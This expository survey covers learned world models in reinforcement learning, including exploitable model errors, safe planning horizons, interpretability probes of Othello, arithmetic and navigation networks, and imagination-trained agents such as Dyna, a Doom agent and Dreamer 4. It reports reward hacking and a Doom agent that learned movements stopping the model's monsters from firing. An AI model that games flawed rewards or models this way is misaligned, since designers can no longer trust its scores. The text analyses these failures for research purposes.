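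If a model is value equivalent for all deterministic policies, the best policy in the model is provably also the best in the real environment. The model may still be wrong about policies that choose at random. In one example, the model gives the wrong value to a coin-tossing policy that can wander back and forth between two states, which no deterministic policy can do.

The guarantee fails if the set omits even one deterministic policy, because that policy might be the only optimal one and the model might underestimate its value. This condition is hard for a learning agent to meet, because it has tried only a few policies. Grimm and colleagues show, with some simplifications, that the training objective of the game-playing program MuZero favours correct values only for the program's current policy.

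Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured how much an agent's success depends on which parts of the state its model mispredicts. The agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in an 8-by-8 grid. Twelve numbers described the state, but only six, such as the positions of the agent and the key, affected the task. The agent planned with two models whose total prediction errors differed by just 1%. It succeeded in 97% of episodes with the model whose errors were confined to the irrelevant numbers, and in 37% with the model whose errors also affected the relevant ones.

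Small errors in the relevant numbers didn't lower the success rate either, because the planner rounded positions to the nearest cell. The rate fell sharply only once the errors were large enough to put the agent or the key in the wrong cell.

Wang and colleagues knew which numbers mattered because they had designed the grid, and their planner looked up the true value of each predicted state. They report that an attempt to estimate relevance from a learned model failed. Relevance also depends on the task. In a second version of the grid, a colour that had previously made no difference determined which of two goals was safe. Reusing a value-equivalent model for a new task is therefore risky, because an error that is harmless under one reward may be disastrous under another.

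### Reversed rankings

If a model overvalues every policy by the same amount, the agent will still choose the right one. What matters for the choice is how the model ranks policies. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define exploitation in these terms. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

real value of A > real value of B, and predicted value of B > predicted value of A.

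The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, which means the set includes some policy and all sufficiently small adjustments to its action probabilities. On such a set, the model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the environment does, or every policy has the same value in either the model or the environment.

The theorem shows that if the model and the environment rank policies differently at all, they rank some pair in opposite orders. This doesn't follow from the definition alone, because a difference in rankings could consist only of ties, where two policies are equal under the model but one is better in the environment.

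The proof treats value as a function of the policy. At each policy, the *gradient* is the direction of small change that increases value fastest. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, x and y. Near some policy, each unit of x adds 1 to the real value and each unit of y adds 0.5. The model predicts the effect of x correctly but overestimates the effect of y as 0.6. If the agent raises x by 0.010 and lowers y by 0.018, the real value rises by 0.010 − 0.009 = 0.001, but the predicted value falls by 0.0108 − 0.010 = 0.0008. The policies before and after this change are therefore a reversed pair.

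An adjustment like this exists wherever the gradients of real and predicted value point in different directions, so avoiding a reversal requires them to point the same way throughout the open subset. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the real and predicted rankings must then agree on all policies. With finitely many states, value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and if the gradients of two such functions are aligned in one small region, they are aligned everywhere. Policies with equal real value must therefore also have equal predicted value.

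The theorem still applies when the agent is restricted to the set of all policies within some fixed distance of the best achievable value, or to the set of all nearly deterministic policies. An inaccurate model cannot be exploited if it is value equivalent for every policy, however wrong its other predictions are. But most errors that affect values at all would probably make the gradients point in different directions somewhere. The theorem then guarantees a reversal, but it does not establish how large the reversal is or whether a training method would find it. In the example above, the loss was a thousandth of a point.

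The theorem does not cover finite sets of policies, on which a flawed model may produce no reversals. Bhamidipaty and colleagues know of no general conditions that would guarantee this. For *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a flawed reward instead of a flawed model, earlier work proved that for a finite set of policies there is nearly always an imperfect reward that causes no reversals. The equivalent claim about models is false, but in the counterexample every possible model ranks the three policies correctly, because one always earns 1, one always earns 0 and the third must fall in between.

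### The safe horizon

Since tiny reversals are hard to avoid and rarely matter, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a weaker standard. A model is ε-exploitable if A is really better than B by more than ε, while the model puts B ahead of A by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 and δ defined as before, they prove that this cannot happen if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than

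H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If one policy is better than another by more than ε but the model predicts that it is worse by more than ε, the model's errors about the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so its error about at least one of them must be more than ε. Lobel and Parr's bound limits this error, and H is the horizon at which that limit equals ε.

| Largest probability error δ | H if ε = 0.1 | H if ε = 1 | H if ε = 10 |
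|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 11 | 37 |
| 0.001 | 11 | 33 | 106 |
| 0.0001 | 32 | 101 | 322 |

For ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. Reducing the model's error δ a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, extends the safe horizon about ninefold, from 11 steps to 101.

The horizon grows this slowly partly because ε is held fixed. A reversal of 1 point is an eleventh of the most an agent can earn over an effective horizon of 11 steps, but only about 1% of the most it can earn over 101. If a designer accepts reversals of up to an eleventh of the maximum value at any horizon, the same formula allows 1,001 steps when δ is 0.0001, and the horizon grows almost in proportion to accuracy.

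A designer can always bring the agent's effective horizon within the safe limit by lowering γ, but this changes the agent's goal. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, a reward 50 steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. The agent may then rank policies consistently but give almost no weight to the consequences the designer cares about. A shorter horizon can still be the better choice when the model is poor. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Nan Jiang and colleagues that an agent with little data should plan over a shorter horizon.

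The formula also describes a worst case. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that its limit is reached in an environment where one action keeps the agent in a rewarding state and the other risks losing that state for good, while the model swaps the effects of the two actions. Typical mistakes may do much less damage. In a three-state example with γ = 0.9, they compared two faulty models, considering only policies that use the same action probabilities in every state. One model had δ = 0.81 and a largest reversal of 0.66, although the formula allowed 8.79. The other was more accurate, with δ = 0.64, but its largest reversal was 4.35. A small enough δ therefore gives a guarantee, but the model with the smaller δ is not reliably the safer of two.

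### Dynamics error and reward error

Agents that learn by imagination training usually learn to predict rewards as well as states, and mistakes in either can mislead them. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separate the two. For a deterministic environment, they prove that

|V − V̂| ≤ ρ/(1 − γ) + γK(1 + P)d / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL(1 + P))]

As above, ρ is the largest reward error and d is the largest error in the predicted next state. K limits how sharply the reward can change with the state or action, and P limits how sharply the policy's action can change with the state. L now covers changes in the action as well as the state.

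The first term is the error in value from misjudging rewards along the correct path, and the second is the error from following the wrong path. With γ = 0.9, K = 1 and L = P = 0.5, a reward error of 0.01 can change a policy's value by 0.1, and a state error of 0.01 can change it by about 0.42. If L rises to 0.7, the same state error can change the value by about 2.5, because small deviations persist for much longer.

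The proof requires γL(1 + P) to be less than 1, so when γ is close to 1, the environment and the policy together must hardly magnify differences. Many physical tasks break this condition. A millimetre can make the difference between a box staying on a shelf and falling off, so no moderate value of L describes what happens at the edge.

Timor and colleagues use the bound to ask how a designer should divide a data budget between recorded transitions, which teach the model how states change, and reward labels, which may require human judgement. The best split depends on how quickly each kind of error falls as data is added. In a synthetic control task, the state error fell in proportion to N^(−0.11), where N is the number of samples, and the reward error in proportion to N^(−0.96). Ten times as much data therefore reduced the state error by about 22% and the reward error by about 89%. This difference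 is plausible because the model must predict many numbers for a state but only one for a reward, though the exact rates are specific to that task and network.

Reward error falls faster with more labels than state error does with more transitions, so it soon becomes too small to matter. Most of the money is therefore better spent on transitions, which reduce the remaining state error. If those rates held at every scale, minimising the bound would require nearly sixty times as many transitions for every tenfold increase in reward labels, so a shrinking share of the transitions would need a label as the budget grew. Cheaper labels or a shorter horizon would justify spending more of the budget on labels.

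The direction of this advice is more reliable than the quantities. The bound held in all 525 of Timor and colleagues' test cases, but it was typically about 65 times larger than the real error. When they used its worst-case constants to calculate the best ratio of transitions to labels in one group of tests, the result was typically about 2,000 times too high. Replacing the constants with measured sensitivities brought the calculated ratio within about 5% of the best one in a set of simple nonlinear cases. Measuring those sensitivities requires testing how the policy's value responds to changes in the model, which may be impractical for large systems.

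Timor and colleagues prove that if reward labels are wrong at random, with the high and low errors balancing out, a standard training method still moves the policy in the right direction on average, and more rollouts reduce the noise. But if the labels consistently favour certain states or actions, more rollouts only make the policy move more consistently in the wrong direction.

### Finding out how wrong the model is

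Using the safe horizon requires knowing δ, the largest error over every state and action, including those the agent has never tried. Establishing the error takes many tries even for one action in one state. Suppose the action moves a box half the time. To estimate that probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, the robot needs about 9,600 tries, and to estimate it to within 0.0001, it needs about 96 million. In this case, extending the horizon from 11 steps to 101 takes ten thousand times as much data, unless the agent can assume that different states follow similar rules.

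The difficulty is worse when the true state is hidden. Bhamidipaty and colleagues assume in their proofs that there are finitely many states and that the policy can observe them, and they leave hidden and continuous states to later work. The storeroom robot could not measure δ by counting outcomes alone, because it never sees whether a box is heavy.

Testing a model on recorded experience measures its average error in familiar situations, and that average can be low even if δ is large. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) constructs a small game, Beacon, to show this. A wrong move loses at once, so players who move at random rarely survive to the late rounds, while the best players always do. A model that is wrong only about the late rounds can pass every test on random games and still give a skilled player wrong predictions.

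An agent that improves its policy inside a model may move into such regions because the model is wrong about them, as engineers have observed. A mistake that makes an unfamiliar action look rewarding leads the agent toward it, whereas the storeroom robot's mistake about third pushes kept it from trying them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the usual precautions, including short rollouts and uncertainty estimates from several separately trained models. These models may disagree where data are scarce, but they can also share the same mistake.

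## Small networks trained on worlds with known rules

Researchers can come close to measuring a model's largest error in a world they have written themselves, though nobody can measure it in the real world. They know every state and rule of the world they wrote, so they can train a network only on observations from it and then compare what the network has learned with the truth.

Researchers usually start examining a network's internals with a probe. Suppose a network is given the moves of a board game, and a probe trained on its activations correctly predicts which squares are occupied. The activations then contain that information, but the network may not use it. A powerful probe may also compute the board position itself from traces of the moves in the activations. To check for this, researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights and measure how much worse it does.

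An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the activations the probe reads. Researchers change the activations, but not the input, until the probe decodes a different board. If the network then predicts moves that are legal on that board, its predictions depend on those activations. It may still have other ways of reaching the same answer.

### An agent that infers hidden properties

In *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (2019), Ried, Eva and colleagues built an agent so simple that they could read its concepts directly from its memory. Its world contains 27 objects, which differ in mass, electric charge and size. Each property has three possible values, but the agent sees each object only as a number from 1 to 27. It can perform six experiments, two for each property. For example, the results of hanging an object from a spring and of hitting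 it both depend on its mass. In each round, the agent receives an object, picks an experiment and predicts which of three outcomes will follow. A correct prediction earns a reward.

The agent's memory has three layers: 27 nodes for the objects, nine middle nodes with no assigned meaning, and 18 nodes for the possible predictions. To predict, the agent takes a random walk from the object's node through one middle node to a prediction, following stronger connections more often. A reward strengthens both connections on the path. Once the agent is confident about one experiment on an object, a "boredom" rule makes it try the others.

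After five million rounds, the agents predicted at least 90% of outcomes correctly, and their middle nodes had become labels. Three of the nodes might stand for light, medium and heavy. Each object would lead mainly to one of these nodes, and each node would lead to matching predictions for the spring and the blow. Ried and colleagues analysed the connections of 20 agents to estimate the number of hidden variables, and their estimates averaged 3.00.

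These labels helped the agents predict new combinations of object and experiment. When the researchers withheld all feedback about one experiment on one object, the agents predicted its outcome correctly 69% of the time on average, though results varied widely. An agent without a middle layer could only guess, and was right a third of the time. For example, an agent that has never hung object 14 from a spring may have learned to treat it as heavy by hitting it, and it has already learned from other objects what heavy things do to springs.

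Agents with a middle layer learned more slowly. Agents without one reached about 90% in 10,000 rounds, 500 times sooner. With four hidden variables instead of three, the three-layer agents needed 50 million rounds. Ried and colleagues made the problem easier by providing exactly as many middle nodes as there were values to represent, and by letting each experiment depend on only one property. Preliminary tests suggested that extra nodes would slow learning slightly, while too few would seriously hinder it.

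### How Othello networks encode the board

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to continue lists of moves such as "C5, C4". They gave it no description of the board or the rules, such as the fact that C5 is next to C4 or that discs change colour.

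After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games cannot explain this, because a network trained without any of the games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

A *linear* probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, misclassified at least 20% of the squares. A probe with an extra layer misclassified as few as 1.7%. Its error rate was about 26% when the network had random weights, so its accuracy depended on the network's training. Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match.

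In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) repeated this test on 1,000 positions. Judged against the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 2.72 errors without an intervention and 0.12 with one.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the network encodes the board more simply than it had seemed. A linear probe could read only about 75% of squares correctly as black, white or empty, but it could read up to 99.6% as "mine", "yours" or empty, where "mine" means the player about to move. A disc is black if it is mine on black's turn or yours on white's turn. If "mine" and black's turn are written as +1, and "yours" and white's turn as −1, the disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, which a linear probe cannot calculate because it can only add. The rule for legal moves is also simpler in terms of "mine"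 and "yours", because it is the same for both players. This fits the proof in which a bias towards low-degree solutions selects the variables that make the training tasks simple.

With the right variables, adding a single vector was enough to change a disc's colour, leaving only 0.10 errors. Adding a different vector erased a disc and left 0.02 errors.

The network's internal board does not account for everything it does. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes reached the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable, increasingly often towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use shortcuts when few empty squares remain. Interventions on the board still worked in those positions, with about 0.11 errors, so the shortcuts apparently operate alongside the board. A 2024 LessWrong analysis, cited in *What Has a Foundation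 Model Found?*, described the network's calculations as a "bag of heuristics", though many local rules could together still produce a consistent board.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the finding beyond one network in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* by training seven language models of different designs on Othello. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without supervision, and strong similarities between the board features the models learned.

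### Beliefs about a state that stays hidden

A list of Othello moves completely determines the board. In most worlds, observations leave some doubt about the state, so the best a predictor can do is keep a belief about it. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested whether a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol learns to keep such a belief. The symbols came from a random process with three hidden states.

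Suppose a process has three states, A, B and C, and each produces its own letter 80% of the time and each of the other two letters 10% of the time. Between letters, the process stays in the same state 90% of the time and otherwise moves to one of the other two at random. If all three states start out equally likely and the first letter is "a", the probability of state A rises to 80%. If the next letter is "b", the probabilities become about 56% for B and 38% for A.

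We can plot any three probabilities that add up to 1 as a point in a triangle, with one corner for each state. Each new letter moves the point according to a fixed rule that squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller region. Repeating this for every possible sequence of letters can produce a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. The researchers could calculate this fractal for the process in the experiment before looking at the network.

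They then searched the trained network's activations for a flat, two-dimensional slice that matched the triangle, and found one in which the points closely reproduced the predicted fractal. The network predicted symbols better when the match was closer. This is stronger evidence than a probe that reads a single label would give, because a detailed shape had to match. But it is evidence only about what the activations contain. The process also has no actions, so the result doesn't show whether a network would learn what actions do.

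### From memorising sums to a general rule

Othello and the three-state process show what networks have learned by the end of training, while arithmetic has given researchers a clear view of how a general rule forms during training. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. Researchers often train a network on some of the 12,769 possible sums on a "clock" with 113 positions. The network first memorises its training examples and fails on the others. Much later, its performance on unseen sums suddenly improves, a phenomenon known as *grokking*.

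*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes what one such network learned. The network converts each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The network's clock has 113 positions, so neighbouring numbers are only about 3° apart and a single clock hardly separates the right answer from the ones next to it. The network uses five clocks whose hands turn at different speeds, and picks the answer that best fits all five.

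The researchers found that the weights of the network's last layer lie almost entirely along ten directions, the sine and cosine for each of the five speeds. When they replaced parts of the network with the corresponding steps of the clock calculation, performance did not fall and sometimes improved, which is hard to explain unless the network was already doing something very similar.

The sudden improvement had a gradual cause. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes three phases of learning, each with steady progress on some internal measure. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the parts of the general rule form smoothly while memorised answers still interfere with its output. Training also includes *weight decay*, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, which favours the rule because the rule is simpler than a store of memorised answers. Accuracy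 on unseen sums jumps after the rule has formed, while the network is losing the memorised answers. Tests of performance alone would therefore have missed the rule while it was forming.

Other networks can solve the same problem in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews findings that changing the training settings can produce different mechanisms, and that some simpler networks use every available frequency (clock speed), while one-layer transformers use far fewer.

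*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that a network trained on modular multiplication, unlike those trained on addition, used all the frequencies equally. It did not try to extract a complete rule from the network. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this apparent complexity came from using the wrong mathematical tool to analyze the network. Multiplication becomes addition if we write each nonzero number as a power of a suitable base. On a 7-position clock with base 3, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Arranging the numbers by their exponents reduced the network's code to a few frequencies, which could be read as the same kind of clock.

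As with the black and white discs, researchers found a messy code when they used the variables that seemed natural to them, and a tidy one after they changed variables. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned no model.

### When two histories lead to the same state

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) test networks using only their outputs. They use an idea from the Myhill–Nerode theorem of the 1950s, that two histories lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are possible after both. For example, if two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, any directions valid for one are valid for the other.

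Checking only the next step is a much weaker test. Vafa and colleagues describe a variant of the game Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that has no information about the board and treats every column as playable still predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore measure two things over longer continuations. *Compression* is the share of cases in which a network treats two histories as equivalent when they lead to the same state. They sample up to 30 continuations that the network rates as plausible after one history, and count a failure if it rates any step of any of them as implausible after the other. *Distinction* concerns histories that lead to different states. Of the continuations that actually separate the two states, its recall is the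 share that the network also treats as separating them.

They trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. One learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering. All three did very well on the usual tests. Almost every next turn they predicted was legal, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations in at least 91% of cases. The longer tests gave different results, as did the same tests on the networks that Li and colleagues had trained on Othello.

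| Training data | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes or games with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Taxi, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Taxi, random wandering | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 1% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 99% |

For the last column, the researchers overrode the network at one step in ten and took the legal turn or move it ranked lowest. They always left a way to reach the destination. For the network trained on shortest routes, overriding only 1% of steps reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 66%. (Quanta's account of closed streets in Manhattan refers to this experiment.) The network trained on random wandering still completed 93% of its routes when they overrode it half the time.

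Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route could not otherwise make sense. The resulting maps contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. To check whether scattered errors could have caused this, they corrupted correct routes at the same error rate, and the map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

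Training on varied behaviour seems to help, though the comparisons do not isolate variety. There were far more random Othello games than championship games, and the network trained on random wandering had more routes to learn from than the other taxi networks. Size alone is unlikely to explain the taxi results, because the network trained on altered distances was as large as the one trained on wandering and learned from 31 million routes, but scored no better than the one trained on 2.9 million shortest routes. The detours also put the networks trained on shortest routes and altered distances in unfamiliar situations, because a shortest route never includes a wrong turn. But a navigation system has to cope with such situations, since plans often go wrong in practice.

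The compression test may be stricter than safe behaviour requires. The network trained on random wandering failed it half the time but still handled most detours. The network trained on random Othello games nearly passed it, which supports the earlier probe and intervention results by an independent method.

Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that fully specified the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, the model treated them alike in only 21% of cases. The best model on this measure, Qwen 1.5 (110B), scored 53%.

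These models are several generations old. Their scores are also hard to interpret, because one inconsistent answer in five pairs counted as a failure. If a model represented the puzzle perfectly but got 10% of its answers wrong at random, its answers would be consistent on a given pair 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and on all five pairs only 37% of the time. Random errors alone would lower its score to GPT-4's if about 16% of its answers were wrong. The puzzles are therefore weaker evidence of incoherent internal models than the taxi routes, for which the researchers ran a separate check on random errors.

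### What a network does with a new task

A network can track the state of its world while performing the task it was trained on, but not use that state when learning new tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tests for this with an *inductive bias probe*, which examines how a network generalises from a small amount of new data. Although it is called a probe, it does not read the network's activations.

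In a simple example, an agent moves along a line of five positions, starting from the first. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both take it to position 2. The researchers first train a network to predict legal moves. Then they give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and *fine-tune* the network (train it further) on 100 sequences, each labelled by its final position. If the network has learned to represent sequences by position, it should give the same label to new sequences that end in the same position. The researchers repeat this with 100 random sets of labels. One score measures how consistently the network treats sequences that end in the same position, and another measures how well it separates those that end in different positions. Both run from 0, for an uninformative network, to 1.

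Networks did well on lines with very few positions but did worse as the number of positions grew. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for consistency and 0.68 for separation, while a recurrent network (one that updates a running memory at each step) scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both always predicted legal moves.

The main experiment concerned gravity. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits, and Isaac Newton later derived them from a law of force that also explained much else. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions extremely well, explaining more than 99.99% of their variation. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. In Newton's law, this is proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance:

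F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The network's predictions were poor. The researchers used *symbolic regression*, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, all nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses and positions, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

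A planet's mass can hardly be inferred from the original orbits. The simulated planets were so light that the sun barely moved, and the simulation ignored their pull on one another, so a heavy planet and a light one would follow the same path. No network could learn m₁ from such data, which is another case of the identifiability problem. The researchers partly answered this objection in the force-law test by giving the network the correct force at two points on each test orbit. One point would be enough to fix the product m₁m₂, leaving only distance to vary. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where more about the masses can be inferred from the motion, and the law it implied was still wrong.

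A smaller test used three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received an orbit with ten force values filled in and had to supply the rest, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most results were poor, although the models' training data certainly included text about Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and a model that failed it may simply not have recognised the problem.

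When the researchers fine-tuned Othello networks to reconstruct the board, many of the reconstructions were wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. In the labelling test, networks also tended to confuse different boards more often if the same moves were legal on both. These results suggest that training to predict the next move favoured information relevant to that move. Similarly, the theorems about agents show that looking only one step ahead does not require a model of the environment.

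These findings can be reconciled with the evidence that Othello networks encode the whole board, because the tests measure different things. Interventions show that a network uses the board to predict moves. The inductive bias probe tests whether it relies on the board when it has to learn arbitrary labels from a hundred examples. The original training did help with more natural questions. After fine-tuning, transformers that had learned to predict moves could report which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for transformers that started from random weights. They had evidently learned a good deal about the board, even though they did not rely on it for every new task.

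A network can recover Newton's law of gravity from orbital data if its design already includes the right assumptions. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* cites a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues did this by building Newton's laws of motion into the network. This approach works only when people already know much of the structure they want the network to find.

### Planning without a built-in model

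Most of the networks described so far only predict sequences, but an agent has to choose actions. Researchers call an agent *model-free* if it learns to act from rewards without a component that predicts its environment. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies such an agent, a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The paper uses probes and interventions to look for plans inside the network and examines how they emerge during training.

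*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studied recurrent agents in a larger world called ForageWorld. An agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators on a 96-by-96 grid, but can see only the 99 squares around it. Food runs out where the agent eats, so it has to move on and come back later. Each episode takes place on a new map.

The agents first explored in widening loops and then travelled directly between places where they had found food. They preferred places they had visited recently and places where they had seen more food, and they avoided places where they had met more predators. A linear probe could use an agent's 512 memory values to predict its position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than a baseline built from its average movement. Simmons-Edler and colleagues take this as a sign of planning.

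During training, however, the agents also had to report their current position relative to where they started. When the researchers removed this task, the probe did no better than chance, and the agents performed worse in large arenas. As Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) stress in a summary of the work, the agents had no training objective for planning or for a world model. Because of the position task, though, the result does not show that rewards alone produce a map that a probe can read.

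A future position that a probe can read from an agent's memory also does not have to come from a plan. If the agent knows where it is and tends to follow regular loops, its current position already partly predicts where it will be in 50 steps. A fairer baseline would predict the future position from the agent's current position, direction and habits. Researchers could get even more convincing evidence by changing the destination that the probe reads from memory and seeing whether the agent goes there.

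Even then, the memory might predict only the paths this agent normally takes. Baltieri and colleagues would call that a joint model of the agent and its environment, and it may contain no information about actions the agent never chooses.

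## Agents trained inside the models they have learned

The agents in Sokoban and ForageWorld learned by acting in the game, and any model they formed was a by-product. Engineers can also build a world model on purpose and let an agent practise inside it. First, the agent or a person gathers experience, and the engineers fit a model that predicts the next state and the reward. The policy then chooses actions in rollouts from this model, and a learning algorithm makes actions that led to more predicted reward more likely. Some agents return to the environment for new experience and repeat the cycle. Others never return, so the quality of their initial model limits their practice.

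### Dyna and the changing maze

Sutton tested an early version of this loop, called Dyna, around 1990 in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. Dyna mixes real steps with imagined ones. In both, the policy picks an action, and the program receives a next state and a reward, then adjusts the policy and its estimate of each state's value. The next state comes from the world in a real step and from the model in an imagined one. The program updates the model only from real steps.

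Sutton's agents had to cross a maze on a 6-by-9 grid, with a reward only at the goal. An agent that took no imagined steps learned roughly one more move per trip, working backward from the goal. An agent that took 100 imagined steps for every real one worked out most of the route during its second trip and generally followed the shortest path by its fourth.

After the agents had learned the maze, he changed it. When he blocked the short route and opened a longer one, two of three versions of Dyna found the new route after about 800 steps. When he left the old route open and added a shortcut, only one version found the shortcut. That version added a bonus to the reward for any action it had not tried in the real maze for a long time. The bonus grew with the square root of that time, so an action untried for 10,000 steps got ten times the bonus of one untried for 100.

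An agent that follows a blocked route runs into the barrier, and this real step can correct its model. But an agent with a working route has no reason to visit the place where the shortcut opened, and every trip it imagines there ends at a barrier that no longer exists. For the same reason, the storeroom robot never made a third push. The bonus solves this problem, but the exploring agent earned slightly less while the maze stayed the same. In *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991), Sutton accepts that the learned models Dyna plans with will often be wrong.

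### A video game inside a neural network

Zidan and colleagues describe an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber as a controller with a separate module that learned to predict its future inputs. Decades later, in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of a video game. They chose a level of Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the agent has to dodge for as long as possible. One network compressed each frame into a short code, and a second predicted the next code and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary algorithm then improved a tiny policy network on imagined games that consisted only of these codes.

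In early runs, the agent found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing. This trick was a clear case of model exploitation, since it earned a high score in the learned game but did not work in Doom. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

The remedy was to make the learned game less predictable. The second network produces probabilities for the next code, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how random the program's draws from them are. Ha and Schmidhuber found that a higher temperature made the model's flaws harder for the agent to exploit. A trick that depends on the monsters behaving in one exact way often fails when their behaviour varies, while dodging still works. An agent trained this way survived for an average of 1,092 time steps in the real game, where 750 counted as solving it, although it had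 scored much lower in the harder, learned version.

The added randomness made policies that relied on the model's errors earn less reward, but it did not correct those errors. The designers still had to test the policies in the real game to find out whether the randomness had worked.

### How Dreamer 4 predicts Minecraft

Imagination training is most developed in the Dreamer agents. Dreamer 3 learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft by alternating between practice in its model and about 1,400 hours of real play. It received small images and a list of its possessions, and it could craft tools with simplified commands. Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), has none of these aids and plays from the screen alone, using a mouse and keyboard. It learns from 2,541 hours of recordings of hired human players, about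 183 million frames, and then practises only in its model. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond.

Dreamer 4 has two main parts. One, the *tokenizer*, has 400 million weights and compresses each frame from 691,200 colour values to 8,192 numbers. Hafner and colleagues trained it by hiding a random share of each image, up to 90%, and having it rebuild the whole image. This made the videos the model later generated more spatially consistent.

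The *dynamics model*, with 1.6 billion weights, takes the codes and actions of the last 9.6 seconds and predicts the next code. It learns to do this by removing noise. During training, it receives a mixture

τ × (real code) + (1 − τ) × (random noise)

with τ somewhere between 0 and 1, and has to recover the real code. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in several passes. Models of this type typically need 64 passes or more, which is too slow for imagination training. Dreamer 4 needs four, because it has also learned to make one long cleaning step give the same result as two steps of half the length.

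Hafner and colleagues measured what each design choice contributed, using a standard score for how much generated videos differ from real ones (lower is better). Cutting an ordinary model from 64 passes to four worsened its score from 306 to 875, and training it on long steps brought the score back to 329. The largest later gain came from measuring training errors on the predicted clean code, which cut the score from 326 to 151. They suspect that the usual alternative, predicting the direction from noise to code, produces fine-grained errors that build up from frame to frame. The finished model scored 57 and ran at 21 frames per second on a single graphics chip, just above the game's own speed.

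Each frame in a training clip also has its own noise level, so the network is trained to continue from imperfect earlier frames, as it must in every rollout.

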